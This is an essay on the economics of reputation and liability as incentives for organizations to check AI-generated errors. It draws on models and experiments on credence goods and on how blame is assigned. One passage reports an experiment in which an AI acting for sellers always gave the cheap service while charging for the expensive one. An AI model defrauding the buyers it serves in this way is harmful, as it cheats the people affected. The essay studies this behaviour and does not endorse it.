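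The theory also implies that some firms will not check. Klein and Leffler point out that if customers know when a firm will make its last sale, no premium can keep the firm honest in that sale, because it has no later sales to lose. They add that a firm with growing demand needs a smaller premium. A newspaper that expects to close next year therefore has much less reason to protect its name than one that is gaining subscribers.

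### Why news outlets invest in accuracy

Readers judge an outlet's reliability partly by whether its stories fit what they already believe. Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006) showed that an outlet that wants to look reliable may therefore slant its reports toward its readers' beliefs. In their model, the slant shrinks when readers receive independent evidence about what happened, so concern for reputation favors accuracy most when readers can learn the truth.

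This condition matters for AI errors because they tend to be plausible. An invented quotation that sounds like the politician won't surprise anyone, so it does the newspaper no harm until someone looks for the original speech. A search that fails to find a cited paper is the kind of independent evidence the model requires.

Gentzkow and Shapiro later argued, in *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (2008), that competition can also drive outlets to invest in timely and accurate coverage. One reason, according to Chicago Booth's *Truth in Media*, is that the skilled reporters and editors who win scoops also make the rest of the coverage more accurate. The argument assumes that readers value the truth. A field experiment cited in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this assumption, since drawing attention to AI misinformation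 increased engagement with a news outlet.

### When checking pays

An editor can apply the same reasoning to a single article or report. Let c be the cost of checking it, p the chance that it contains a serious error, and r the share of errors that checking catches. Let d be the chance that outsiders find an error once it is in print, and L the organization's loss if they do. Without a check, the organization expects to lose p × d × L. Checking removes a share r of that loss, so it pays when

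c < r × p × d × L

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a firm's AI-assisted reports contain a serious error, that checking catches 80% of errors, that outsiders find 10% of the errors the firm publishes, and that each discovery costs the firm $200,000. The expected loss from an unchecked report is $1,000, and checking prevents $800 of it, so the firm should be willing to spend up to $800 checking each report.

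That would pay for a fair amount of checking. If each footnote takes three minutes to check and staff time costs $100 an hour, checking 40 footnotes costs $200.

The result depends heavily on the chance of exposure. If outsiders found every error instead of 10% of them, the threshold would rise to $8,000, which would pay for 80 hours of work, enough to call everyone the report quotes. If they found only 1%, the threshold would be $80 and even the footnote check would lose money. A rise from 1% to 10% would therefore be enough to make the firm check its footnotes.

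*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025), the most direct application of the older theory to AI, derives almost the same condition from a model of repeat custom. Sellers in the model buy answers from AI companies and can pay to verify them before passing them on. Customers can't see whether a seller has verified an answer, but they leave for good after a hallucination. A seller will verify if doing so costs no more than the reduction in the chance of a hallucination times the discounted value of keeping the customer. This is the condition above with d at 100%, because customers in the model always notice hallucinations.

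The sellers don't verify at all if future sales are worth nothing to them. Otherwise, they verify more when a larger share of their customers would suffer badly from a false answer, so Iyidogan and Ozkes expect more checking in fields such as law and medicine. In their numerical example, sellers also switch to a more expensive AI model, which hallucinates 13% of the time instead of 20%, once these customers make up more than about a quarter of the market. Fear of losing customers may therefore lead an organization to buy better tools as well as check more.

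More thorough checks catch more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checked short AI-written financial briefs containing planted errors. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. At those rates, the first lookup in the worked example would be worth $320 and each later one between $80 and $90, so a quick partial check can be worth the money even when a complete one isn't. The test used only one AI reviewer, and people might do better or worse.

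Some checks are also easy. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, argues that whether a firm can use a tool depends more on the cost of checking its output than on how often it makes errors, and notes that finding out whether cited passages exist "costs almost nothing". The argument from reputation is therefore stronger for invented sources, which are easy to catch and expose, than for misread ones.

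### Why exposure may be becoming more likely

The case for optimism rests largely on the belief that d is rising. Software can now check citations in bulk, which is how GPTZero found KPMG's report. Published documents also tend to stay online, where future software can search them. An organization should therefore consider the chance of exposure over a document's whole life, which may be much higher than in the first few weeks.

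More people also have a motive to look for errors. According to CJR, writers often cite the Tow Center for Digital Journalism incorrectly and misquote its researchers. Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, contacted the center and CJR after finding a suspicious article about one of CJR's issues. The errors came from Peter Vandermeersch, whom Mediahuis later suspended. Researchers who have been misquoted several times are likely to read the next article about their work carefully.

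Press Gazette reports that the first complaint in the Crikey case came from Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, who wrote on LinkedIn, "Shame on you, @crikey_news." Walsh was objecting to undisclosed AI use, not a false statement, but his post shows how easily an expert can publicly embarrass a publisher.

These examples show that errors have become easier to expose, but outsiders may not be finding a larger share of them, because the number of errors may be growing even faster than the number of people looking for them.

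### Why established names have the most to lose

A new firm in Shapiro's model has to sell good work at the price of bad work until it has proved itself. In the example above, it would lose $40,000 on its first report and earn this back through later premiums of $4,000 each. An established firm has already paid that cost and would have to pay it again if it lost its reputation.

Klein and Leffler make a similar point about logos, signs and advertising, which are worth little to a firm whose customers have left. They argue that heavy advertising can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the firm has a lot to lose.

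A large organization may also sell many services under one name. Rasmusen (2012), in *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, extends Klein and Leffler's model to this situation and finds that a firm can use its reputation in one market to make its promises credible in another, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one product. If a consultancy's tax clients choose it partly for its reputation in health policy, an invented source in a health report puts the tax business at risk too.

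Famous organizations probably face a higher d as well as a higher L. The New York Times has more readers who might spot a false quotation than a local newspaper does, and a company that sells citation checkers gets more publicity from catching KPMG than from catching a small firm.

### Reputation as part of the cost of AI

Some recent models of AI adoption count damage to reputation as a cost of using AI. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) consider an organization that gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after allowing for risk. The model adds a penalty to the AI's ordinary cost for three risks: unreliable output, breaches of regulations, and public backlash or loss of trust. The organization decides how heavily to weight each risk. If a person costs $900 per report and an AI costs $200, the organization will use the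 AI unless the AI's risk penalty exceeds the person's by more than $700.

The model shows how reputation could affect the decision, but not how much it does, because the user assumes the risks and their weights. It also doesn't include a separate decision about how much to spend on monitoring. An organization that fears for its name gives the task to a person in this model, but uses the AI and verifies the output in the model by Iyidogan and Ozkes.

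Adena and colleagues apply the theories of Klein and Leffler, Shapiro, and Gentzkow and Shapiro to news outlets that use AI images. They suggest that an outlet may lose more by looking like "the kind that uses AI" than it gains in productivity. An outlet could suffer this loss without making any error, so it has a reason to avoid AI or hide its use, as well as a reason to check.

The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that the cost of producing work with AI is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. *When we cannot keep up with verification*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarizes their conclusion as an advantage for companies that "can stand behind what AI creates for them". A trusted name would then become more valuable, which would raise L. But their argument also implies that c will rise for complex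 work, which would make the condition for checking harder to meet.

Companies have been warning investors about this risk for years. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) quotes Microsoft's August 2018 annual filing, in which the company said flawed algorithms could lead to "brand or reputational harm". Vien (2025) reports in Fortune that 72% of S&P 500 companies listed AI as a material risk in their 2025 filings, up from 12% in 2023. Reputation was their most common concern, mentioned by 38%, and hallucinations were among the reasons they gave. Brian Campbell of The Conference Board, the business research group that counted the filings, calls reputational risk "the most immediate and visible threat from AI adoption".

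These warnings show that large companies know about the danger. The warnings are weak evidence that anyone checks more, because adding a paragraph to an annual filing costs far less than checking a company's reports.

### What the view predicts

If this view is right, exposure should cost an organization much more than checking would have. The loss need not be ruinous. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, a $200 footnote check pays for itself if exposure would cost more than $50,000.

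The loss should also fall mainly on the organization that published the error. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm made what they bought. Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses* warns that customers rarely distinguish an AI's mistake from the company's own. That is a law firm's opinion, not a measurement, but if it is correct, blaming the software will not protect an organization much.

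Finally, if this view is right, organizations should check more after a scandal, even one at another organization. A consultancy that sees Deloitte refund part of a fee has reason to raise its estimates of p, d and L. To test this prediction, researchers would need to observe checking itself. A new AI policy would not be enough evidence, since Ars Technica already had a written policy on AI when it published the invented quotations.

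## The view that reputational loss is too weak to secure checking

An organization that worries about its reputation will consider how an AI error could harm it. It has much less reason to consider the harm to its competitors, or to a client who acts on false information. For this reason, people who doubt that reputation is enough argue that an organization can value its name, estimate every risk correctly and still check too little.

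### Losses that fall on other people

The earlier condition for checking included only the organization's own loss, L. Let S be the loss to similar organizations when outsiders find an error, and H the harm to readers or clients, who suffer it whether or not anyone finds the error. Society as a whole gains from checking when

c < r × p × (d × (L + S) + H)

In the earlier example, outsiders found 10% of published errors, each discovery cost the organization $200,000, and checking a report was worth $800 to the organization. Suppose also that S is $100,000 and H is $5,000. Checking is then worth another $400 to similar organizations and $200 to clients, so its total value to society is $1,400. A check that costs $1,000 would be worthwhile for society, but the organization would lose $200 by making it.

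The gap widens in proportion as exposure becomes rarer, because H does not depend on d. If outsiders found only 1% of errors, the organization would skip even the $200 footnote check, although it would be worth $320 to society.

S is uncertain and could be negative. If clients leave the exposed firm for its competitors, the competitors gain. In the first example, a $50,000 gain for them would close the gap.

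### Why members of a group neglect a shared name

In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole offers an explanation of how a group can lose its good name and fail to recover it. He treats a group's reputation as the sum of its members' individual reputations, which outsiders observe only imperfectly. The 1993 working-paper version sets out the model in terms of suppliers and clients.

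Some suppliers always do honest work and some always cheat. The rest are opportunists, who do whichever pays better. In each period, a supplier meets a new client, who can offer either valuable or routine work. Cheating does more damage when the work is valuable. If the supplier has cheated before, the client learns of it only some of the time and otherwise sees a clean record.

If most suppliers are honest, a clean record is good evidence of honesty, so clients offer valuable work to anyone who has one. Opportunists then have a record worth protecting. In the simplest version of the model, they stay honest if

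G < δ × x × (B − b)

Here G is the gain from cheating once, x is the chance that a client learns of past cheating, and B and b are what the supplier earns from valuable and routine work. The discount factor δ is how much the supplier values the next period relative to this one. If valuable work pays $50,000 more than routine work and δ is 0.9, a 50% chance of discovery deters any cheating that saves less than $22,500, while a 10% chance deters only cheating that saves less than $4,500.

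If all the opportunists cheat, a clean record means much less, because many cheats have one too. Clients therefore offer everyone routine work as a precaution. An honest opportunist would get the same work as a cheat and so gain nothing from honesty, which means the clients' suspicion is justified. Tirole calls honesty in such a group "a low-yield investment".

The same suppliers, clients and gain from cheating can produce either outcome, depending on the group's history. Tirole imagines a single period in which cheating pays so well that every opportunist does it. Having spoiled their records, they keep cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but clients cannot tell them from the others, so they face years of suspicion however they behave. If the suspicion lasts long enough, they cheat as well, and the group never recovers. A brief crackdown doesn't help, because suspicion outlasts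 it. Tirole presents this persistence as an example and does not claim it holds in general.

The model fits freelancers better than it fits organizations with names of their own, such as the New York Times and Deloitte. An editor who has bought a story from a fake freelancer has little way to tell an honest newcomer from the next fake, whereas everyone knew which errors were the Times's and which were Deloitte's. But clients cannot see how thoroughly any consultancy checks its work, so they may judge its checking by what they have heard about consultancies in general. Newfoundland and Labrador's new bidding terms similarly treated every bidder alike.

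Tirole also applies the model inside a firm. Customers see the average quality of the firm's products and don't know which worker made which, so a worker has a selfish reason to be careful only if the firm might catch them being careless and dismiss them, and if the job is worth keeping. Jobs at firms with poor reputations are worth less.

A consultant who doesn't check the footnotes saves their own time but risks the whole firm's reputation. The firm has to make that risk matter to the consultant, and a written policy may not be enough. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* reports that three lawyers at the American firm Butler Snow filed invented citations despite firm-wide AI policies and warnings.

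### Clients who cannot tell what they bought

The argument from reputation also depends on customers eventually noticing bad work. They may not notice it in credence goods, which buyers struggle to judge even after use. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, note that economists use the term in two ways. In the first, a driver whose car runs again knows that the repair worked, but not whether a cheaper one would have worked too. In the second, a shopper who buys organic vegetables cannot tell them from conventional ones.

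Consultancy and policy reports resemble the vegetables. A checked report and an unchecked one can read the same, and a government that follows one report's advice never learns what would have happened if it had followed another's. But public reports have one advantage, since anyone can look up their sources.

Sellers of such goods can take advantage of buyers in several ways. A mechanic can do too little to fix the car (undertreatment), do more than it needs (overtreatment) or bill for work not done (overcharging). A report with invented sources is undertreatment if the advice is wrong, and overcharging if only the evidence is missing.

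In an experiment with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues tested what keeps sellers honest. Over 16 rounds, sellers learned whether each buyer needed a cheap or an expensive service, then chose which to provide and which to charge for. Buyers in some groups could identify sellers and remember how each had treated them, while sellers in other groups were anonymous. The experimenters also varied the rules. The table shows the results without competition. Efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

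| Rule | Undertreatment, anonymous sellers | Undertreatment, identifiable sellers | Efficiency, anonymous sellers | Efficiency, identifiable sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 56% | 18% | 27% |
| Buyers see which service they got | 60% | 38% | 16% | 30% |
| Sellers must solve the problem (liability) | Impossible | Impossible | 84% | 72% |

Liability made far more difference than reputation. Without any rule, sellers overcharged 62% of the time when buyers could identify them, compared with 88% when they couldn't. Buyers also traded more when sellers were identifiable, but undertreatment hardly changed. Undertreatment seemed to fall when buyers could also see which service they had received, but the difference was not statistically significant.

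These buyers knew more than many consultancy clients do, because an undertreated buyer earned nothing from the service and saw this at once. Only 32% of undertreated buyers traded in the next round, compared with 57% of those who had received good service. But the buyers could not read about a seller's other customers in a newspaper, which is how most people learn of an AI error.

Publicity may do little to prevent cheating. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research, describes a laboratory experiment in which public records of sellers' behavior did not reliably reduce it. They conclude that research has found no systematic effect of reputation on fraud in credence goods markets.

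The most telling example for this view comes from Schneider, who took a car to real garages while posing either as a newcomer looking for a reliable mechanic or as someone about to leave town. More than half of the repairs were unnecessary. The prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on how often this happened, but it cut the average diagnosis fee by about 37%. The mechanics seem to have competed for regular customers on the fee, which customers could judge. An organization worried about its name might likewise publish an AI policy, which clients can read, without checking its footnotes any more carefully.

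Some evidence counts against this view, including a field experiment, cited in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), in which online ratings improved the service customers received. Some people also behave well without any threat. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, 27% of anonymous sellers with no rules to follow provided the right service every time. Conscience would reduce errors, but neither side of the dispute relies on it.

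### Experiments with AI of hidden quality

Erlei adapted the same kind of market to AI. Groups of four buyers and four sellers met once. A buyer earned 10 points minus the price if the seller solved their problem, or kept 1.6 points by staying out of the market. In some markets, an AI instructed to maximize a seller's earnings set the prices and chose the service.

With no rules in force, 66% of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44% to 50% approached an AI, depending on the data it had been given. They were right to be wary, because the AI always provided the cheap service and charged for the expensive one. A group of four buyers earned 7.4 points in total from human sellers and between −0.8 and 3.6 from AI sellers. They would have earned 6.4 by not approaching a seller at all. Sellers earned between 5.2 and 10 points per group with AI, compared with 3.2 for humans. When sellers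 were liable for solving the problem, buyers approached humans and AI about equally often.

Erlei then let human sellers decide whether to delegate to the AI, and most did. In the market without rules, sellers earned an average of 1.9 points each when buyers did not know that the AI served only the seller, and 1.1 when they did. Buyers' earnings rose from 1.2 to 2.1 when they knew. Buyers did best, earning 2.9 points, when sellers could choose the AI's goal and buyers could see the choice. Sellers then earned 1.5, more than with an openly selfish AI but less than with a secretly selfish one, so they had a reason to avoid disclosure that would have helped buyers.

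These sellers had no reputation to lose, because nobody met them twice. The experiment therefore measures the temptation that reputation would have to overcome, but not whether reputation could overcome it. The AI was also a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it cheated because cheating was profitable, whereas AI errors in consultants' reports usually have more mundane causes.

A second experiment shows how badly people can judge a group whose members they can't tell apart. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economic idea of a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot distinguish good products from bad ones (the "lemons"). Each of the 330 participants had 30 tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, and could answer each one themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons only 15%. Three, six or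 nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the experimental group.

The ten systems changed after every task, so participants could not return to one that had served them well. They could only learn how good the systems were overall, which makes this close to a test of collective reputation. They learned very little, even though they found out after each task whether the answer was right. Participants overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common. If clients are this slow to notice how good a group is, a member that improves the group's average will get little reward for it.

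Labels showing each system's test accuracy helped, although a third of the lemons also had good scores. When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw the labels avoided the lemons about as well as anyone could have. When nine were lemons, they still chose lemons far too often, and their earnings barely improved.

The labels described quality. A statement that a report was written with AI is a weaker signal, because careful and careless organizations can both truthfully make it. A statement that someone opened every cited source would be more like the labels, if clients could believe it.

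### Courts as a test of embarrassment

Fear of reputational loss should make lawyers check their court filings, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up citations and judges name offenders in public rulings. If it can't secure checking there, it is unlikely to do so for a long report that nobody has a reason to attack.

In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama ruled on the Butler Snow lawyers in Johnson v. Dunn, writing that the usual reprimands and modest fines were "insufficient deterrents". Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track* quotes her reasoning that "If fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents", there would be fewer cases to cite. EDRM had by then counted at least 144 in the United States and 234 worldwide. Manasco removed the lawyers from the case and referred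 them to the bar authorities.

Her inference is weaker than it sounds. Lawyers were increasingly using AI, so the number of cases could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. The count also leaves out lawyers who checked their own citations after reading about a colleague's humiliation. The cases show that embarrassment does not deter all lawyers, but they don't show what share it deters.

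### Remedies from outside

People who think reputational loss is too weak want someone else to make errors cost the organization more. In the first example, a penalty of $150,000 for each discovered error would make the organization value checking at $1,400, as society does. If outsiders found only 1% of errors, the penalty would have to be $600,000 to have the same effect, because the organization would pay it less often.

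Some court sanctions have grown toward such sums since the $5,000 fine in Mata v. Avianca. According to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*, a federal appeals court ordered two lawyers to pay more than $100,000 for briefs that cited invented cases.

Clients can write penalties into their contracts. Deloitte gave a partial refund for its Australian report, which cost roughly US$290,000. A full refund would be more than enough to secure checking in the first example. A client can also use the contract to require suppliers to declare their use of AI, as Newfoundland and Labrador now does, so that it at least knows what to check.

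Liability has the strongest experimental support, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer warn that it may work better in theory than in practice. A patient may stay ill after good treatment, and a repaired car may break down for a new reason. A health ministry's plan can similarly fail for reasons unrelated to the consultant, so bad results are poor evidence of bad advice.

This problem mostly does not arise with invented sources, because they are easy to prove false. A contract could therefore make a supplier liable for every citation. But the supplier might then check that its sources exist and neglect their contents, which was the more serious problem in KPMG's report.

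Disclosure is easier to require than liability, but it raised efficiency less in the experiments. In Erlei's market without rules, letting sellers choose their AI's goal and showing buyers the choice raised efficiency by about 20 percentage points, while liability raised it by about 35. The experimenters also guaranteed that these disclosures were true. Erlei points out that without regulation, every seller would have a reason to claim good intentions, and buyers would learn to ignore the claims.

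### The case against outside rules

Rules cost money even when a report has no errors. In the first example, the $1,000 check would leave society $400 better off, so a rule that added more than $400 of paperwork to each report would do more harm than good. Buyers may also pay higher prices for their protection. In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, average prices rose from 7.1 to 7.8 points under liability, although buyers' average profits doubled because they received better service.

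Harsh penalties can also discourage useful work. EDRM's *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025) questions whether the five faulty citations in Johnson v. Dunn warranted severe public sanctions, and argues for weighing deterrence against fairness and responsible use of AI.

A more serious objection is that penalties may reward concealment. An organization can reduce its expected loss by making fewer errors or by making them harder to find, for example by citing fewer sources or keeping the report private. Halving the chance of discovery from 10% to 5% would save the organization in the first example $500 on each unchecked report. With the $150,000 penalty, it would save $875. Heavier penalties also give anyone who has already made an error more reason to deny it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) excerpts a 2026 ruling in which Manasco found that a lawyer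 who had misused AI "intentionally misled the court" on several occasions, though one case cannot show that heavier penalties cause such behavior.

The risk of losing clients gives an organization a reason to hide errors, just as the risk of a fine does. Rules have an advantage, though, because they can treat an organization that reports its own error differently from one that denies it. The judge in Mata did this when he punished the lawyers largely for standing by the invented cases they had cited.

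### What to expect if reputation is too weak

If this view is right, organizations that publish AI errors should lose little or recover quickly. How small the loss must be for the view to hold depends on the cost of checking. With the other numbers in the first example unchanged, a $1,000 check pays for itself only if exposure costs the organization more than $250,000, so a loss of $100,000 would be painful but too small to justify the check.

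If this view is right, careful organizations should also lose something when others publish errors, through suspicion or extra demands from clients. Such losses would distinguish the two views more sharply than the size of the loss, because the argument from reputation depends on the loss falling mainly on whoever published the error. But even if careful organizations lost nothing, readers and clients would still bear the harm from errors that nobody found.

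If this view is right, we should expect organizations to respond to a scandal by putting more effort into what outsiders can see, such as policies and apologies, than into checking. We should also expect some to become less willing to say they use AI, and checking to increase mainly where a court, client or regulator demands it.

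## Who is blamed for a known error, and whether admitting AI use helps

An organization that publishes an AI error can blame the software. If outsiders accept this excuse, the organization loses less from AI errors than from human ones and has less reason to check for them. Researchers have tested the excuse many times, but mostly with invented stories about banks, cars and hospitals. Only a few experiments involve something an organization published.

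### When the software makes a good excuse

Srinivasan and Abi found in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) that consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm caused harm than when its staff did. In one experiment, which comes fairly close to publishing, 157 people read about an electronics retailer whose advertisement for a Covid-19 charity appeal promised to "Destroy the Chinese Virus". Some read that computer algorithms had designed the advertisement, and others that managers had. All read that the company had apologized and changed the headline. They could then donate up to 150 cents of their pay through the retailer. Those who had read about algorithms gave 21 cents on average, while the others gave 8. However, the headline was offensive rather than false, so the experiment did not test how readers react to an invented fact.

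Another experiment featured a website that had given bad financial advice to poor young couples. The 233 participants could help the site by suggesting career tips for young adults. They offered an average of 3.2 tips when an algorithm had made the mistake and 2.5 when an employee had.

Blaming an algorithm reduced the damage from an error but did not eliminate it. In a preliminary study, 403 people rated an investment company. When nothing had gone wrong, the company scored 5.55 if it relied on algorithms and 5.31 if it relied on employees, not a significant difference. After an error that lost customers' money, it scored 4.55 with algorithms and 3.63 with employees. The error lowered the company's rating by 1.0 points when an algorithm made it and by 1.7 when a manager did.

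Srinivasan and Abi attribute the difference to how much of a mind people see in whoever or whatever made the error. In an experiment about faulty cruise control in Fiat Chrysler cars, 251 participants rated the source of the error on abilities such as planning, thinking and telling right from wrong. Employees scored 4.87 out of 7 and an algorithm 3.65. Participants also held the algorithm less responsible for the harm, and those who assigned less responsibility thought better of the brand. These judgments about mind and responsibility explained only part of why participants viewed the brand more favorably when an algorithm made the error.

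If the explanation is right, the excuse should weaken as the software seems more human. Four further experiments tested this. The table shows participants' average attitude toward the organization after the error, where higher scores are better.

| What went wrong | Algorithm's error | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Investment losses, unnamed program | 4.25 | 3.63 |
| Investment losses, program called Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 |
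| Offensive posts on Twitter, ordinary algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 |
| Offensive posts on Twitter, machine-learning algorithm | 4.21 | 4.20 |
| University used wrong test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 |
| University misjudged applicants' personalities | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Clothes chosen without the customer's involvement | 3.82 | 3.37 |
| Clothes chosen together with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 |

The advantage disappeared when the program was given a man's name, learned from data, or worked interactively with customers. It reversed when the task was a matter of judgment.

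ChatGPT and similar tools did not exist when these experiments took place, but they have most of the features that removed the advantage. They learn from data, they work by conversation, and some have human names, such as Claude. People also use them for writing, which takes judgment. A newspaper that blames a chatbot should therefore expect less sympathy than a bank that blames a calculation. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments varied one feature at a time, and newspaper readers never talk to the chatbot that a reporter used.

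### When people judge the organization more harshly

The university in the table did worse when an algorithm misjudged its applicants than when its employees did. In a later experiment by Srinivasan and Abi, 368 people read about the faulty cruise control and Fiat Chrysler's plan to prevent a recurrence. When the company promised more supervision by managers, it also did worse after an algorithm's error (4.13) than after a human one (4.63). When it promised more technological supervision, it did better after an algorithm's error (4.71) than after a human one (4.15).

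This is awkward for publishers, because the obvious response to an AI error is to promise that editors will check the software's output. Readers may want different things from a newspaper than from a carmaker, though. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a survey of 2,000 UK adults for the BBC in spring 2025, 43% said they would be more likely to trust AI use in news if someone fact-checked the output. Respondents were answering a general question, not reacting to a specific error, so the survey does not contradict the experiment. But it suggests that checking matters to a large minority of the audience.

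In the same survey, 63% of people looked to the government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, but Ipsos reports that people still held media brands directly responsible for it. This suggests that a publisher can't pass responsibility for what it publishes to its software supplier or to the state. The survey did not compare how responsible people would hold a brand for a machine's error and for a reporter's.

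Experiments comparing blame for people and machines have conflicting results, and many measure blame for the machine itself. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) summarize several in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. In a study by Awad and others, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than usual when both it and the human driver made mistakes. Franklin and others found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

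People who judge an AI more harshly may not judge its owner more harshly. In another study that Nguyen and colleagues cite, participants read scenarios based on publicized AI failures. When a scenario described a moral violation, they considered the AI's behavior more wrong, but did not consider the behavior of the organization, programmers or users more wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research on real jurors, who expected better conduct from corporations than from individuals and were suspicious of injured people who sued. A company might therefore face a stricter standard than a freelancer, whether or not it used AI.

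The evidence that organizations suffer more for a machine's failure than for an employee's is thus fairly narrow. It comes from a task that people think requires human judgment and from a company that promised closer human supervision. It is hard to tell whether this evidence applies to published text. Writing a policy report requires judgment, but a made-up footnote is a plain factual mistake, more like a wrong test score.

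### Why the nearest person takes the blame

In most of the experiments above, either an algorithm or a person made the error. In publishing, a person has usually worked with the software and should have checked its output. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,801 participants, on how people assign blame in such partnerships.

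Participants read about a two-member team that processed loans at a bank. One member was human, and the other was either an AI system or a second human. An audit found that the team had done something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not determine which member was at fault. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

The human's share of the blame was 7 to 14 points larger when the other member was an AI. In the fourth experiment, people judging someone else gave the human employee 64 points when paired with an AI and 55 when paired with a colleague. People who imagined being the employee gave themselves 56 and 45. They accepted more of the blame when paired with an AI, even though nothing in the story showed that they had done anything wrong.

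Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, or how free each member seemed to be to act. In the second experiment, with 602 participants, the human's share was about 12 points higher when working with an AI, and differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for about five of those points. The results did not support two other explanations, since working with an AI did not make participants feel that their worth was threatened, and their beliefs about whether the AI had a mind did not account for the effect.

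Both sets of experiments may reflect the belief that software does not really choose what it does. If software fails on its own, that belief reduces the total blame, which benefits the brand. If a person was working with the software, the blame shifts to that person. A reporter who pastes a chatbot's summary into a story is much closer to the second situation. But participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank, so the experiments can't show whether blaming the employee spares the employer or harms it further. They were also not preregistered, meaning that the researchers did not publicly commit to their analyses in advance.

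Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) reacted similarly to stories about AI systems that misbehaved while talking to someone. In every story, some blamed the person for not understanding what the system could and couldn't do. Others blamed the programmer. Those who knew more about AI often suspected a badly written prompt.

Journalists seem to agree that people are responsible for AI errors. In interviews for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), six participants held a human author or editor responsible, mostly when discussing hypothetical errors. One of them also held management responsible, unless an employee had been negligent or had skipped the approval procedure. This participant argued that no organization could "put 15,000 people in place to double-check" AI text.

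The interview study compares this to a "moral crumple zone", a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a front-line worker can absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, describes the same problem, in which journalists remain formally accountable while losing some control over how the content is produced. Both works concern published text, but they describe how newsrooms assign responsibility, and readers may assign it differently.

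Ars Technica fired the reporter who had used the AI tool, and the New York Times faulted its reporter in a note for not checking. If readers think like the participants in the loan experiments, they will find it believable that the reporter was to blame. They may still ask why the outlet employed someone who didn't check, or why no editor checked.

### Human errors that an AI catches

People also judge experts harshly for mistakes that do no damage. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being a patient and watch a simulated ultrasound scan for blood clots. The technician either made no errors or made two and corrected them, so the scan always succeeded. Depending on the version, the technician consulted a reference book, the technician asked an AI for help, or an AI monitored the scan automatically. The analysis also included 157 people from an earlier experiment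 in which an expert gave academic advice.

The errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert, including perceived expertise, integrity, trust and willingness to use the expert again. Among the 219 participants who saw an AI, neither trust in the AI nor trust in the expert and the AI as a team changed significantly. The researchers did not test whether the expert lost significantly more trust than the AI.

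This result suggests that good software does not protect the reputation of a person whose errors it catches, at least when the client is watching. Publishers have an advantage over ultrasound technicians here, because newspaper readers normally see only the corrected version. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show whether people forgive an AI that does.

In the medical setting, technicians were also rated as more expert when the AI monitored them automatically (5.71 on average) than when they had to ask it for help (4.99) or had no AI (4.61). There was no such difference in academic advising. An organization that routinely has AI check every document might therefore look more competent than one that lets authors decide whether to use it, but the evidence comes from only one of the two settings, and neither involves published work.

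### Where blame goes when it can't stay with the AI

An AI system cannot pay damages or lose its job, so blaming it has consequences only if the blame shifts to someone else. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes by asking 199 people in the United States to act as jurors. Each judged two of four cases of accidental harm, which involved a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, lost business data and scammers who used AI to fake a kidnapping. Jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that offered it (the deployer) and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again among the other three.

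In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one of their cases. They did so in about four in ten judgments of the leaked manuscript and the lost data, where the AI's provider had contributed to the harm, but in only 16% for the fake kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan.

Jurors often did not shift the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, although one could argue that they should, just as an employer is liable for an employee. Three jurors each began by giving 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The first moved all of the AI's share to the company, which then had 55%. The second raised the other three shares in proportion, to 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 45% for the user and 30% for the company, down from its original 40%.

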